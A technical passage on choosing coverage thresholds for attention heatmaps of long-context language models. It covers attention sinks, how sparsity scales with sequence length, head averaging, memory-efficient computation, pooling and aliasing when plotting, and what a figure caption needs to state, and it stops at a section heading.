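Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 changes the average scores little. Nguyen and colleagues mark the drop on RULER as a degradation, but it is only 0.08 points, and the table in *FlexPrefill* shows a gain of 0.16 for the same model and the same change. Nguyen and colleagues also write that 0.97 does not improve retrieval, but their own task scores show gains of 4.6 points on key-value retrieval with Llama, and of 10.5 on passage retrieval and 14.6 on passkey retrieval with Qwen. One would expect such gains if some heads resemble Row A, where a slightly higher threshold includes positions beyond the sink.

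CRISP still does better than coverage 0.97 on all four retrieval tasks. The most convincing result is on key-value retrieval, where it scores 17.8 points higher than coverage 0.95 and nearly matches full attention. The passkey gain is larger, at about 28 points, but harder to interpret because full attention scores only 0.3 on that task. CRISP therefore cannot simply be restoring information that the full map would have supplied.

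CRISP also changes how the method sorts heads into types, and this accounts for some of the gains. The new cut-off alone raised Qwen's InfiniteBench average only from 25.5 to 25.7, but it raised Llama's from 47.4 to 48.7, which was all of CRISP's gain on that model.

Both methods pool weights into blocks of 128 tokens instead of filtering single rows. They estimate these weights from the last block of queries and always keep the first and last blocks. CRISP also keeps at least 1,024 tokens in each direction (columns and diagonals), a minimum taken from FlexPrefill, so even a heavy sink cannot shrink the selection to one key. We can infer that the lesson applies to a row-by-row heatmap, because the arithmetic of Rows A and B holds for any weights that sum to 1. The benchmark scores don't measure how many rows of a real map resemble Row A or Row B.

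### Leaving out the sink

The most direct remedy is to remove the sink from the row and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020), an early visualisation tool, has a switch that does this by hiding special tokens and renormalising the remaining weights so that subtler patterns show up.

In Row A, the keys other than the sink hold 0.04 of the attention weight. Dividing their weights by 0.04 gives 0.375 and 0.25 for the informative keys and 0.00375 for each background key. The informative keys now come first, but they sum to only 0.625, so the filter adds 87 of the 100 background keys to reach 0.95. Removing the sink stops the filter from keeping only the sink, but most of the keys it now keeps are background.

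This happens because the same α is stricter once the sink is gone. If the sink's weight is σ, the tail can hold at most (1 − α)(1 − σ) of the original row, which is the same as a threshold on the full row of

1 − (1 − α)(1 − σ)

That comes to 0.998 for Row A and 0.985 for Row B, so leaving out the sink requires a lower α. At 0.60, the filter keeps exactly the two informative keys in each row. But choosing 0.60 required knowing which keys were informative, and we don't know that in advance for a real map.

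The method also needs a rule for what counts as a sink. Removing only the first token is simple but misses sinks elsewhere. Oskin counts the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any key that takes more than 5% of the weight in a passage. The 5% cutoff could also remove a column stripe at an informative key, which a heatmap should show. The caption should therefore list the excluded keys. As with a learned sink, a strip beside the map should show how much weight they held in each row. The excluded weight matters less if the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output, but a heatmap can't show whether it does.

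Zhang and colleagues instead keep the sink and set a minimum number of keys per row, taking every key that either a top-k filter or a coverage filter selects. At equal sparsity, this gave errors of 0.167 on the peaked map and 0.371 on the flat one, about as good as the better single filter on each map. With k = 3 and α = 0.95, it recovers the informative keys in Row A but still keeps the 17 background keys in Row B. It also marks at least k keys in every row, even where only the sink has appreciable weight.

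### A cut-off relative to the background

CRISP sets aside the first and last blocks, averages the weight of the remaining blocks, and keeps every block above that average. A multiplier can raise or lower the cut-off. Nguyen and colleagues call this multiplier α, although it is unrelated to a coverage threshold, and recommend a value of 1.

The same rule works on single keys. Without its sink, Row A has a weight of 0.04 spread over 102 keys, an average of about 0.0004. Both informative keys are above this average and every background key is below it. Row B's average is about 0.003, which also separates all the informative keys from the background keys. Unlike coverage, the rule works on both rows with the same setting.

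The rule's main weakness is how it handles flat rows. In the flat eight-key row from the previous section, the average is 0.125, so the rule keeps the four keys with weights of 0.13 and 0.14 and drops those with 0.11 and 0.12. The map then shows half the row because of differences that may mean nothing, and the kept keys hold only 53% of the weight. CRISP itself uses a coverage threshold instead for heads that spread their attention widely.

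One heavy key can also raise the average enough that the rule drops a lighter informative key. If the informative keys in Row B weighed 0.238 and 0.002, the rule would drop the 0.002 key, although it is more than three times as heavy as a background key. Nguyen and colleagues tried the median in place of the mean to guard against this, but benchmark scores changed by less than 0.7 points and neither version was consistently better. They did find that the cut-off hurts performance on tasks that combine information from many places, because it can discard blocks that are close to average. They attribute CRISP's slightly lower RULER score with Llama to this.

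*Training-free sparse attention based on cumulative energy filtering* (2026) also argues for adapting the threshold to each row. In video generation, its method produced fewer visible artefacts than top-p and top-k filters at similar sparsity, though this part of the comparison relies on screenshots.

With a background cut-off, the share of softmax weight kept in a heatmap varies from row to row, so the map loses the guaranteed minimum per row that a coverage threshold provides. If the map always includes the nearest keys, as CRISP does, those cells need their own colour.

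### Plotting every threshold

You can also plot the kept count against α before choosing a threshold. This takes no extra attention computation, because a sorted row already gives the kept count for every α. The running total after m keys is the highest α that those m keys can satisfy.

The shape of the curve is more informative than any one point on it. Row A stays at one key until α passes 0.96, rises to three, and then climbs steeply once α passes 0.985. Row B starts its climb at 0.94. In each row, the bend is where the filter has kept all the keys that stand out and starts adding background keys. A row with uniform weights has no bend because its kept count rises linearly with α.

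*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) plots the same curve with its axes swapped, showing the total weight on the n heaviest positions, and uses it to choose how many positions to include in a later comparison. In its small models, at 32K and 64K tokens, the 10,000 heaviest positions held most of the weight on average.

Averaging the curves of many rows can hide the bends, because each row's curve bends at a different α. A few individual curves, or the median and quartiles over all rows, preserve more of the shape. The curves leave out position, so they can't show whether the kept keys form a stripe or a window. A single map can show both position and threshold if the colour of each cell indicates the lowest α at which the filter keeps it. This map takes more memory than a black-and-white one, and a reader has to learn the colour scale, but a viewer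 can raise or lower the threshold without filtering again.

### What would justify 95%

The 95% threshold is a convention, and other papers use other values. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts the keys that hold 75% of the weight for the last token of each context. *Adamas* (2025) uses the smallest set of keys that holds 90% of the weight as its reference for which keys a speed-up method should find. Lin and colleagues set the threshold to 95% for Llama models but 85% for Longchat, another open model. Counts of kept keys are not comparable between papers that use different thresholds, even for the same model and text.

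The error bound from Lin and colleagues holds for every α, so it doesn't single out 95% either. Justifying a particular threshold with it would also require separate evidence of how much error the model tolerates. *vAttention* (2025) adds that a coverage threshold isn't the most efficient way to reach a given error bound.

Zhu and colleagues set α, the window size and the share of rows to sample by testing 22 requests of 25,000 to 96,000 tokens, and then checked the result on benchmarks. Someone who wants to claim that a heatmap shows the keys a model needs would have to run a similar test with the exact kept sets, on the model and kind of text in question.

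To support a claim about how the map looks, it is enough to draw it at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 and check whether the same stripes stand out. If they do, 0.95 is as good as any value in that range. If they don't, the curves can help to explain why. A stripe may be missing at 0.95 because a heavy sink takes up most of the weight, as in Row A. In Row B, the filter keeps so many background keys at 0.98 that a stripe which is clear at 0.90 may be hard to see.

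## Choosing the sequence length, the prompts and the heads

Filtered maps get emptier as texts get longer. Zhu and colleagues ran their hidden-sentence measurement on ChatGLM2-6B at six lengths, and the previous section used only the longest. At α = 0.95, the average sparsity degree rises from 88.00% at 4K tokens to 95.84% at 128K. The third column of the table converts each percentage into the number of keys kept in an average row.

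| Length | Sparsity degree | Keys kept per row | Sparsity degree of a fixed 256-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 88.00% | 246 | 87.9% |
| 8K | 90.74% | 379 | 93.8% |
| 16K | 92.52% | 613 | 96.9% |
| 32K | 93.88% | 1,003 | 98.4% |
| 64K | 94.89% | 1,674 | 99.2% |
| 128K | 95.84% | 2,726 | 99.6% |

(These counts take 4K as 4,096 tokens and 128K as 131,072. Taking 128K as 128,000 gives the figure of about 2,660 in the previous section.)

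As the text grows 32-fold, the average query uses only 11 times as many keys, so the map gets emptier even though the count rises. Each doubling of the length cuts the kept share by about 20%, so the count grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Over the same 32-fold range, the growth is similar at other thresholds, with a factor of 9.4 at α = 0.90 and 11.6 at α = 0.98. A caption should give both the percentage and the count, because it is fair to describe the same data as attention getting sparser with length or as attention spreading over more keys.

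The last column describes an imaginary head that always keeps the 256 most recent tokens. Its sparsity degree climbs from 87.9% to 99.6% as the sequence gets longer, because the triangle grows while the band stays the same width. A rising sparsity degree alone therefore doesn't show that a head has become more selective. ChatGLM2's average rises more slowly than the imaginary head's, as one would expect if many heads use more keys on longer texts.

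The series comes from one model and one artificial task, and its 128K point lies outside the model's context window, which Zhu and colleagues give as 96K tokens. But *Token Sparse Attention* (Jo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sparsity rises steadily with length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when its method drops a fixed share of the attention weight.

An average row also has fewer keys than the full text. In a 128K map, it has about 65,500 keys, and the last row has twice as many. If the number of kept keys grows with length at the same rate within a map as between maps, the filter keeps about 1.7 times the average in the last row, or roughly 4,600 keys. This matters when comparing a whole map with a study of decoding, which covers only the last rows.

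A single run on a long text can show how the number of entries kept in each row changes with sequence length. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the top-left corner of a 128K map is exactly the map of the first 4K tokens, unless the model rescales positions according to the total length. The number kept can therefore be plotted against the row number. But the content also changes along the text, and a question at the end of a prompt may produce more concentrated attention than the document before it, so the plot needs several texts.

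### A few bright cells can hold little of the weight

Suppose a row has ten keys with a weight of 0.02 each and 50,000 keys that share the remaining 0.80 evenly. Each of the ten has 1,250 times the weight of each of the 50,000, so a map shaded by weight shows only those ten cells, although they hold just 20% of the row's weight. To reach 95%, the filter has to keep another 46,875 keys, so it fills in almost 94% of the row's cells.

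In *Beyond Sparse Weights*, Yang and Li (2026) distinguish the number of large weights in a row from the number of keys needed to reach a given share of the row's total weight. In one of their examples, the scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a suitable cut-off, the number of large weights grows only logarithmically with the row's length, but about 61% of the keys are needed to reach 90% of the weight at any row length.

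They also counted large weights in five language models, at lengths between 4K and 128K tokens. A weight counted as large if it was more than a tenth of the heaviest weight in its row. In 96% to 99.9% of heads, depending on the model, the number of large weights grew more slowly than the length of the text. Heads dominated by a sink or a few columns typically had one to seven large weights. These figures describe how many cells look bright on a shaded map, but they don't measure how many keys a 95% filter would keep.

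### Score gaps and the kept count

Whether the number of weights kept levels off depends on how fast the scores fall across the whole ranking. If G(j) is the gap between the largest score in a row and the j-th largest, softmax makes the j-th largest weight e^(−G(j)) times the largest. A gap that grows like γ log j therefore gives weights that fall like 1/j^γ.

Yang and Li prove a result for steep gaps and another for shallow ones. Suppose that G(j) is at least γ log j − b at every rank, with γ above 1 and b fixed. The weights then fall so fast that their sum stays finite however many keys the row has, and the kept count has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the length:

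kept count ≤ (eᵇ / ((γ − 1)(1 − α)))^(1/(γ − 1)), rounded up

With γ = 2, b = 0 and α = 0.95, the ceiling is 20 keys. If instead G(j) is at most γ′ log j + b′ at every rank, with γ′ below 1, the kept count grows at least in proportion to n^(1 − γ′), where n is the number of keys in the row.

Three idealised rows show how much the slope matters at α = 0.95:

| Weight of the j-th key, in proportion to | Slope of the gap | Keys kept in a row of 4,096 | Keys kept in a row of 131,072 |
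|---|---|---|---|
| 1/j² | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 1/j | 1 | about 2,600 | about 70,600 |
| 1/√j | 0.5 | about 3,700 | about 118,300 |

ChatGLM2's average count grows more slowly than the counts in the last two rows, but it doesn't stay constant as in the first row. The average may combine steep heads with shallow ones, or the gaps may change shape as the text gets longer. We can't tell these explanations apart from an average over heads.

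The theorem applies only if the condition holds at every rank, including ranks that exist only in longer rows, so measuring the slope on a short text doesn't establish the condition. Yang and Li fitted a gap profile at 4K tokens and used it to predict how many keys the models would need at 128K. The prediction was off by more than a factor of 1.5, the limit they had set in advance for success. At a fixed length, the fitted profile beat a shuffled control in five of six models, but the prediction failed at 128K because the share of the heaviest key changed with length. All the profiles came from Wikipedia articles, so the size of the error may differ for code or conversation. Even so, claims about attention at 128K tokens should be based on heatmaps computed at that length.

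### Softmax spreads out as the text grows

A separate line of theory explains why the kept count tends to rise. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) bound each weight using the spread δ, the difference between the largest score M and the smallest score m in a row of n scores. The softmax numerator is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n × e^m, so no weight can exceed e^δ/n. If δ stays bounded as the text grows, every weight must shrink towards zero. They prove that δ is bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary whose heads attend to the whole text.

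This also limits sparsity. If each kept key weighs at most e^δ/n, the filter must keep at least α × n × e^(−δ) keys to reach a cumulative weight of α. The number of kept keys must therefore eventually grow in proportion to the length, and the filter can never drop more than 1 − α × e^(−δ) of a row. In the terms of Yang and Li's theorem, this is a gap with a slope of zero.

How soon the limit matters depends on the spread, δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model. At that spread, no key can hold more than 7.4% of a 4,000-key row or 0.23% of a 131,072-key row, and the filter can never drop more than about 99.7% of a row. But the largest spread in the same model was 14.78, and the bound on a single weight for that head stays above 1 until the row has about 2.6 million keys. The theorem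 therefore guarantees that attention eventually disperses as rows grow, but it puts little limit on a sharp head at the lengths people now plot.

*DashAttention* (2026) describes the same tendency in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly a row spreads its weight. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of keys that would have the same entropy if they shared the weight equally. For softmax attention, the ratio of the entropy to log n approaches 1 as the text grows. A top-k filter limits the entropy to at most log k, so the kept keys alone don't show this growth.

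Dispersion comes from softmax rather than from attention in general. Some models replace softmax with α-entmax, which can give keys a weight of exactly zero. This α is unrelated to the coverage threshold. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that α-entmax can keep each of k high-scoring keys at a weight of 1/k for any length of text, if their scores are far enough above the rest.

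In a long prompt, attention can spread so widely that the filter removes the relevant text. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, a small model had to name the document that answers a query. With 500 documents in the prompt, the correct one supplied 0.91 of the output of layer 19, measured by vector length. With 10,000, it supplied 0.01, although the whole output had shrunk by only 36%, and it received 0.18% of the layer's attention weight. A 95% filter can drop up to 5% of the weight in each row, so it could leave out the whole document and still meet its guarantee. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the log of the number of documents raised the correct document's share to 1.9%, which is still below 5%. The model had trained on prompts of 256 documents, so 10,000 is far outside its training range, and a model trained on long texts may do better.

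Training length also affects maps of short texts. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on longer sequences had sparser attention and lower entropy at every test length from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Two models can therefore produce different maps of the same text because of their training lengths, so a comparison between models should state those lengths. The paper measures sparsity with a cut-off on individual weights, so it doesn't give kept counts.

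### Heads and layers

At 90,000 tokens, the two heads from the previous section have sparsity degrees of 27.4% and 99.8%, so they keep about 32,700 and 90 keys per row. The denser head is in the first layer. Zhu and colleagues found that most layers of ChatGLM2-6B and InternLM2-7B average above 90% sparsity regardless of prompt length, and that the first layer is less sparse than the others.

An average over such heads may not be close to the value for any of them. Suppose that 6% of a model's heads keep 32,700 keys each and the rest keep 90. The mean is about 2,050 keys, a sparsity degree of 95.5%, which is close to ChatGLM2's measured averages. But no head keeps close to 2,050 keys, and the median is 90. A histogram of kept counts over all heads shows the two groups. If there's only room for a few numbers, the median, the quartiles and the largest value are more useful than the mean.

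Averaging the attention weights themselves before filtering is worse. Suppose 32 heads each put 0.96 of their weight on one key, a different key for each head. Every head then has a kept count of one at α = 0.95. In the averaged row, those 32 keys weigh about 0.03 each and the filter keeps all of them, so 32 very selective heads look like a single diffuse one. *DashAttention* identifies the same problem in speed-up methods that combine heads after the softmax and then choose keys from the result.

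Averaging maps cell by cell over prompts distorts them in a different way. A local window and a stripe at the first token stay visible because they are in the same place in every map. A stripe at a name or a heading becomes faint because its position changes from prompt to prompt. In the averaged map, the head can then look as if it depends only on position, even though it may depend on content in each prompt. Averaging the number of keys kept avoids this problem because the counts don't depend on where the keys are.

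Yang and Li sorted heads into three groups before averaging: sink heads, which put much of their weight on the first tokens; heads with a few dominant columns elsewhere; and heads with broad attention. Llama models had many sink heads, while Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b had many broad ones. A single average per model would have mixed these differences in group size with any differences in how the heads behave. The groups describe the shape of a head's attention map and don't identify what the head does.

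Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. Jo and colleagues took the most important 1% of tokens in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that adjacent layers shared a moderate fraction of them, with the overlap falling quickly with distance. Heads within layer 18 also ranked tokens differently. In *Kascade*, Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report much more agreement in the same model. When layers 17 and 18 were restricted to the 256 heaviest keys of layer 16, they captured 99% of the weight they could capture with their own best 256. The results are compatible because Jo and colleagues counted shared tokens, while Deshmukh and colleagues added up weight, which a few heavy keys can dominate. Deshmukh and colleagues also averaged the heads of each layer for this comparison. On either measure, four layers in a row are a poor sample of a model, so it is better to draw layers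 spread through its depth. The sample should include the first layer, reported separately.

### Prompts, and what 256 keys can cover

*Kascade* also reports that in almost every head outside the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 256 keys hold 95% of the attention weight. The prompts come from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They average only 2,300 tokens, so 256 keys are about a tenth of the text. At 128K tokens, 256 keys would be 0.2% of the text, and the measurement doesn't show that they would still hold 95% of the weight.

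Nearly all of the Llama heads need no more than 256 keys, whereas the 246 keys per row that ChatGLM2 keeps at 4K tokens is a mean that includes the dense heads. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, although they are close.

Two measurements on longer texts come with conditions of their own:

- Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, found that the top 256 of 100,000 keys cover most of the weight in most heads of a Llama model, with the first layer again an exception. They left out the first token and the 2,047 most recent ones, which often receive high scores, and averaged over ten prompts. "Most of the weight" is also a looser standard than 95%.
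- *You Only Index Once* (2026) reports that 2,048 tokens, one in sixteen, capture roughly 80% of the full attention weight on books, scientific papers and code. A learned component picks these tokens, so the 2,048 heaviest keys would hold at least as much.

These figures should not be read as a trend across sequence lengths, because the models, the excluded keys and the ways of choosing tokens all differ. They show that a claim such as "k keys hold most of the weight" needs to come with the sequence length, the share of weight, the excluded tokens and the type of prompt.

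Even for one head of one model, the heatmap depends on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues drew maps of the same head for different texts of similar length, and the heavy regions changed noticeably. *Vegas* (2026) uses a version of Qwen3-8B with sparse attention to draft tokens, which the full model then checks. With about 3,000 keys, draft accuracy had not yet levelled off on LongBench-v2, a set of long-document questions, but 3,000 were more than enough on a problem from the AIME mathematics contest. Draft accuracy isn't the same as coverage, and the two kinds of prompt differ in length as well as content. Isolating the effect of content requires cutting the texts to the same number of tokens.

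### How many heads, prompts and lengths

The number of maps needed depends on the claim. One map is enough to show that a head has a stripe at a particular key in a particular text. Showing that most heads of a model have stripes requires a sample of heads and prompts, and showing that the kept count grows with length also requires several lengths.

It is best to measure every head. A program can record the kept counts of all 896 heads of ChatGLM2-6B and plot maps for only a few. Those few should be a random sample, or a sample from each part of the histogram of kept counts, because hand-picked heads tend to be the ones with the clearest patterns. For inspection by eye, a random sample of 59 heads has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a type that makes up 5% of the heads, compared with 40% for a sample of ten.

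By the same arithmetic, a pattern that appears in all of ten randomly chosen prompts could still be missing from as many as 26% of prompts of that kind, at 95% confidence. With 59 prompts, the figure falls to 5%. Looking at more heads doesn't make up for having too few prompts, because testing 896 heads on one document still samples only one text. For this reason, Yang and Li calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole documents. A random sample supports claims only about the kind of text it came from. Fifty-nine novels provide little evidence about source code, so a claim about long texts in general needs samples of several kinds of text, with a separate result for each.

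Three lengths are a sensible minimum, and Yang and Li required that many before estimating growth for any head. A straight line fits any two points, so two lengths can't reveal a curve. Doubling the length at each step, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes the growth easy to read as a ratio. The same documents should appear at every length, and the longest length should be the one the claim is about, within the model's context window. A useful check is to predict the kept count at the longest length from the shorter ones and then measure it.

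## Computing and drawing a map too large to store or print

One head's map of a 100,000-token text has ten billion cells and takes 20 GB in 16-bit numbers, as Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues calculated in *Stream* (2025). Half of that is the empty upper triangle, but using 32-bit numbers, which help to avoid ties, doubles the total. The maps for a whole model are impractical to store. *Untie the Knots* (2024), a paper on training models on long texts, gives 25 TB for the 784 heads of a Qwen2 model at 128K tokens.

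The model can run without storing the map. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to compute exact attention in small tiles that fit in a graphics processor's fast on-chip memory. For each row, the program keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(S − m) over the scores S it has processed. When a new tile raises the largest score to m′, the program multiplies ℓ by e^(m − m′) and then adds the new tile's terms. It updates the row's output in the same way and discards the tile's weights. According to *GatedFWA* (2025), FlashAttention is the default in modern language-model software, so the weights usually don't exist after a run.

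Recomputing any weight in a row takes only the query, the key, and the row's final values of m and ℓ. A key with score S has weight e^(S − m)/ℓ. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) explains that FlashAttention already recomputes weights during training because this takes fewer resources than storing them.

### Filtering in chunks of rows

*Untie the Knots* saved only the queries and keys to disk for its 128K-token maps, and later computed the maps one at a time, at 32 GB each. The coverage filter needs much less memory because it can work on a few rows at a time. With 512 rows per chunk, a 61,000-token map takes 120 chunks of about 125 MB each in 32-bit numbers. Chunking loses no accuracy, but it takes time because the program still computes and sorts every row.

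The queries and keys take far less space than the maps. In ChatGLM2-6B, each query has 128 entries, so the queries of all 896 heads take about 14 GB at 61,000 tokens, while the maps would take 6.7 TB. The saved queries and keys must already include the model's position encoding, or the recomputed scores will be wrong.

Another option is to filter while the model runs. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains how to register a custom attention function, which must return the head's output but can leave out the weights. The user must also register a matching mask function. Without one, the library supplies no mask, so each query can attend to later tokens unless the custom function blocks them. Kept cells above the diagonal are a sign that the mask is missing.

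The space needed to store the kept positions depends on the head. At two bytes per position, a ChatGLM2 head that keeps an average of 760 positions per query needs about 93 MB, and one that keeps 17,900 needs about 2.2 GB. Storing one bit for every cell of the triangle takes 233 MB for any head, which is less than the list needs for the denser head. Neither format stores the weights, so the saved map can't be refiltered at another threshold. A list saved at α = 0.98 with its weights also contains the kept set for every lower threshold.

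If the queries and keys are on disk, it is enough to save m, ℓ and the smallest kept weight for each row. A cell is in the kept set if its recomputed weight is at least that smallest weight. For 61,000 rows, the three values take about 1.5 MB as 64-bit numbers. The tie rule must keep all tied keys, and both passes must use the same arithmetic, since a rounding difference could add or drop cells near the cut-off.

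### Sampling rows

Computing only some of the rows is faster. At the extreme, *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* counts keys for the last token alone. Zhu and colleagues sample 5% of the rows at regular intervals. They tested masks made of the top 5% of columns and a local window. When they picked the columns from the sample instead of from all the rows, the CRA fell from 98.6% to 98.3% in one head, from 80.6% to 74.9% in a second, and from 17.9% to 17.7% in a third. In the second head, the sample must have missed columns that some queries rely on. Cutting the sample to 2% of rows lowered the LongBench score from 833.00 to 809.34, while raising it to 10% brought no gain.

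These tests looked for column stripes, which are the easiest pattern to find by sampling because they appear in many rows. Sampling is much more likely to miss a pattern that appears in only a few rows. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a question, each with its own row, attend to a passage near the start of the text. Taking every 20th row has a 50% chance of including one of the ten, and taking every 61st row has a 16% chance. If the ten rows are scattered at random, a 5% sample misses all of them about 60% of the time. When a prompt ends with a question, it is therefore worth computing every row of the question.

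Sampling rows at regular intervals can also give a biased sample when the text is repetitive. In a table whose lines are 20 tokens long, every 20th row falls at the same place in the line. Picking one random row from each interval avoids this. A sample of 3,000 rows chosen this way gives a good estimate of the average kept count, though it may not produce a good map.

### Pooling into blocks

Pooling replaces each block of cells with one number, such as the block's average or maximum. *SeerAttention* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses maximum-pooled maps to train a component that predicts which blocks matter. It computes these maps by modifying FlashAttention, which already finds each row's largest score in every tile but normally discards it. The modified version saves these scores, converts them to weights with the final m and ℓ, and takes the largest weight in each block, which gives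 exact results. With blocks of 64 × 64, a 100,000-token map shrinks from 20 GB to about 5 MB. The ordinary PyTorch calculation ran out of memory beyond a few thousand tokens, whereas the modified version used about as much memory as FlashAttention-2.

A pooled map can't replace the full rows in a coverage filter. If the maximum of a block is 0.01, a row may have one key of that weight in the block or 64 of them, so the block may hold anywhere from 1% to 64% of the row's weight.

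Filtering first and then pooling the marks is better. As the program processes the rows, it can count how many kept cells fall in each pixel of the final picture. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 counts takes 4 MB. The average for a pixel is its count divided by the number of visible cells it covers, and the maximum is 1 wherever the count is above zero, so a single pass gives both pictures.

The choice between average and maximum pooling may hardly matter for speeding up a model. *PSA* (2025) compared them in a video model at a fixed sparsity of 80% and found only small differences in image quality. But that method uses the pooled values only to decide which blocks are important, so the result may not apply to heatmaps, which show the pooled values to the reader.

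### Thousands of cells in one pixel

When a 61,000-token map fills a panel 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 61 × 61 = 3,721 cells. The table shows how three ways of reducing a black-and-white filtered map affect three patterns in it.

| Pattern | Average | Maximum | One cell per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full column stripe, one token wide | 1.6% intensity | full intensity | 1-in-61 chance of appearing |
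| Local window of 256 tokens | dark band | dark band | dark band |
| Random scatter, 99.9% empty | 0.1% intensity | about 98% of pixels filled | 0.1% of pixels filled |

The stripe fills 61 of the 3,721 cells in each pixel it crosses, or one in 61. Averaging leaves it about four grey levels out of 256 away from white, which in effect erases it. Maximum pooling preserves the stripe but makes it look 61 tokens wide and merges it with any other stripe in the same column of pixels. Drawing one cell per pixel on a regular grid shows either the whole stripe or none of it.

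Maximum pooling creates the opposite problem for the scatter. A pixel stays blank only if all 3,721 of its cells are empty, which has a probability of 0.999^3,721, or about 2.4%, so a map that is almost entirely empty prints as almost solid black. The same could happen with a real head at a sparsity degree of 97.5%, which keeps an average of 93 cells per pixel. Its maximum-pooled map has white areas only if those cells cluster.

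Under maximum pooling, a blank pixel contains no kept cells, but a filled one may contain only one. Under averaging, a dark pixel contains many kept cells, but one that looks blank may still contain part of a stripe. The documentation for Datashader, a Python library for drawing large datasets, recommends comparing the average with the minimum or maximum to find regions that a reduced picture represents badly.

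Drawing one cell per pixel can also create a pattern that isn't in the data, which is called aliasing. Suppose a head has a stripe at every 60th token, perhaps because the text is a table with lines of that length. The full map has more than 1,000 stripes. A picture that samples every 61st column lands on a stripe only once every 60 pixels, so it shows 16 or 17 stripes that appear to be 3,660 tokens apart.

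*Plotly-Resampler* (2022), a tool for plotting long time series, shows the same problem in line charts. Taking every Nth point distorted the curve more than a method that picks points based on the curve's shape.

Plotting software often makes this choice without the user noticing. According to Matplotlib's *Image resampling*, the library's image function smooths a large array by default when shrinking it, so each pixel is a weighted average. The "nearest" setting picks single values and can produce false patterns. The default also smooths after assigning colours, so neighbouring red and blue stripes come out purple, a colour that isn't on the scale.

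It is safest to reduce the map yourself and then draw exactly one pixel per number. A 1,000 × 1,000 array needs axes 5 inches wide at 200 dots per inch. A web page or PDF viewer may still resize the image, so it helps to publish the array as well.

### Colour scales for pooled maps

A logarithmic scale for the share of cells kept can show the stripe and the scatter together. The scale runs from one cell in 3,721, the smallest share above zero, to 1. A one-token stripe fills 61 cells in a pixel, which falls exactly halfway along the scale because 61 is the square root of 3,721. The scatter averages 3.7 cells per pixel, about a sixth of the way along, so the stripe stands out clearly against it.

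The share should be calculated over the visible cells in each pixel. A pixel on the main diagonal has only 1,891 visible cells out of 3,721, so dividing by 3,721 would make a completely filled diagonal look half empty.

HoloViews' *Working with large data using datashader* describes interactive plots that colour each pixel by the number of data points in it and recalculate both the counts and the colours at every zoom. This keeps detail visible, but the same colour can represent different densities in two views, so comparing heads requires a fixed colour scale.

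*Untie the Knots* instead took the largest weight in each block of 16 × 16 cells, multiplied it by 100 and capped the result at 1, producing an image of about 8,000 × 8,000 pixels. Any weight of 0.01 or more gets the darkest colour, so weights of 0.01 and 0.90 look the same. The image works well for locating heavy individual weights, but it doesn't show the kept counts. It also shows an atypical head, the one with the most attention at distances above 1,000 tokens, which was chosen because most heads focus on nearby text.

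### Crops at full resolution

Unlike the reduced map, a crop of 1,000 × 1,000 cells drawn at one pixel per cell shows whether a stripe is one token wide or sixty, and whether it is continuous or made of scattered marks. The program can draw the crop from 1,000 queries, 1,000 keys and the three saved numbers per row, without recomputing the rest of the map.

Each crop covers only about 0.05% of the triangle, so its location matters. One crop on a visible stripe, one on the diagonal and a few at random positions give a fairer view than a single crop of the clearest region. Datashader's documentation recommends looking at many zoom levels to catch sampling problems.

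Some visualization tools avoid drawing the full grid. *iScore* (2024), which presents a tool for studying models that grade summaries, reports that earlier work successfully drew attention between all pairs of tokens for texts under 256 tokens. For longer texts, the tool first shows attention from one selected token to all the others across layers and heads, and the user can then open a single head. This is practical at any length because it needs only one query per head, but a stripe is hard to recognise from one row.

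### What the caption has to state

The caption should let a reader work out what one pixel means. For an imaginary head, it could read:

> This map shows layer 13, head 4 of Model X, chosen at random from 896 heads. The input is one novel of 61,000 tokens. Every row was filtered at α = 0.95, with ties kept and no keys excluded. The average kept count is 760, a sparsity degree of 97.5%. Each pixel covers 61 × 61 cells, and its colour shows the share of visible cells kept, on a logarithmic scale from 1/3,721 to 1. White pixels have no kept cells.

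If the map comes from sampled rows, the caption also needs to include how many rows were sampled and how they were chosen. Software can supply part of this automatically. *Plotly-Resampler* marks the legend whenever it has reduced the data and shows the approximate number of points in each group.

Zhu and colleagues state the length, the threshold and the random choice of heads for their 61,000-token maps, but not how they reduced the maps for printing. A dark stripe in their pictures must be dozens of tokens wide if they averaged the cells, but a single token could produce one if they took the maximum.

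## Naming the pattern and checking it against chance

Zhu and colleagues saw column stripes and local windows in most of their 61,000-token maps, which they filtered at α = 0.95. The maps show four randomly chosen heads from each of layers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of ChatGLM2-6B. They interpreted the stripes as carrying global information and the windows as carrying local information. They also reported diagonals in the less sparse heads.

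They didn't say how many of the 28 maps showed each pattern. "Most" could mean as few as 15, in which case the share of all 896 heads with the pattern could be anywhere from about a third to 72%. Two people may also disagree about whether a map shows a stripe, so the patterns need to be measured rather than judged by eye.

### How much of a map the named pattern covers

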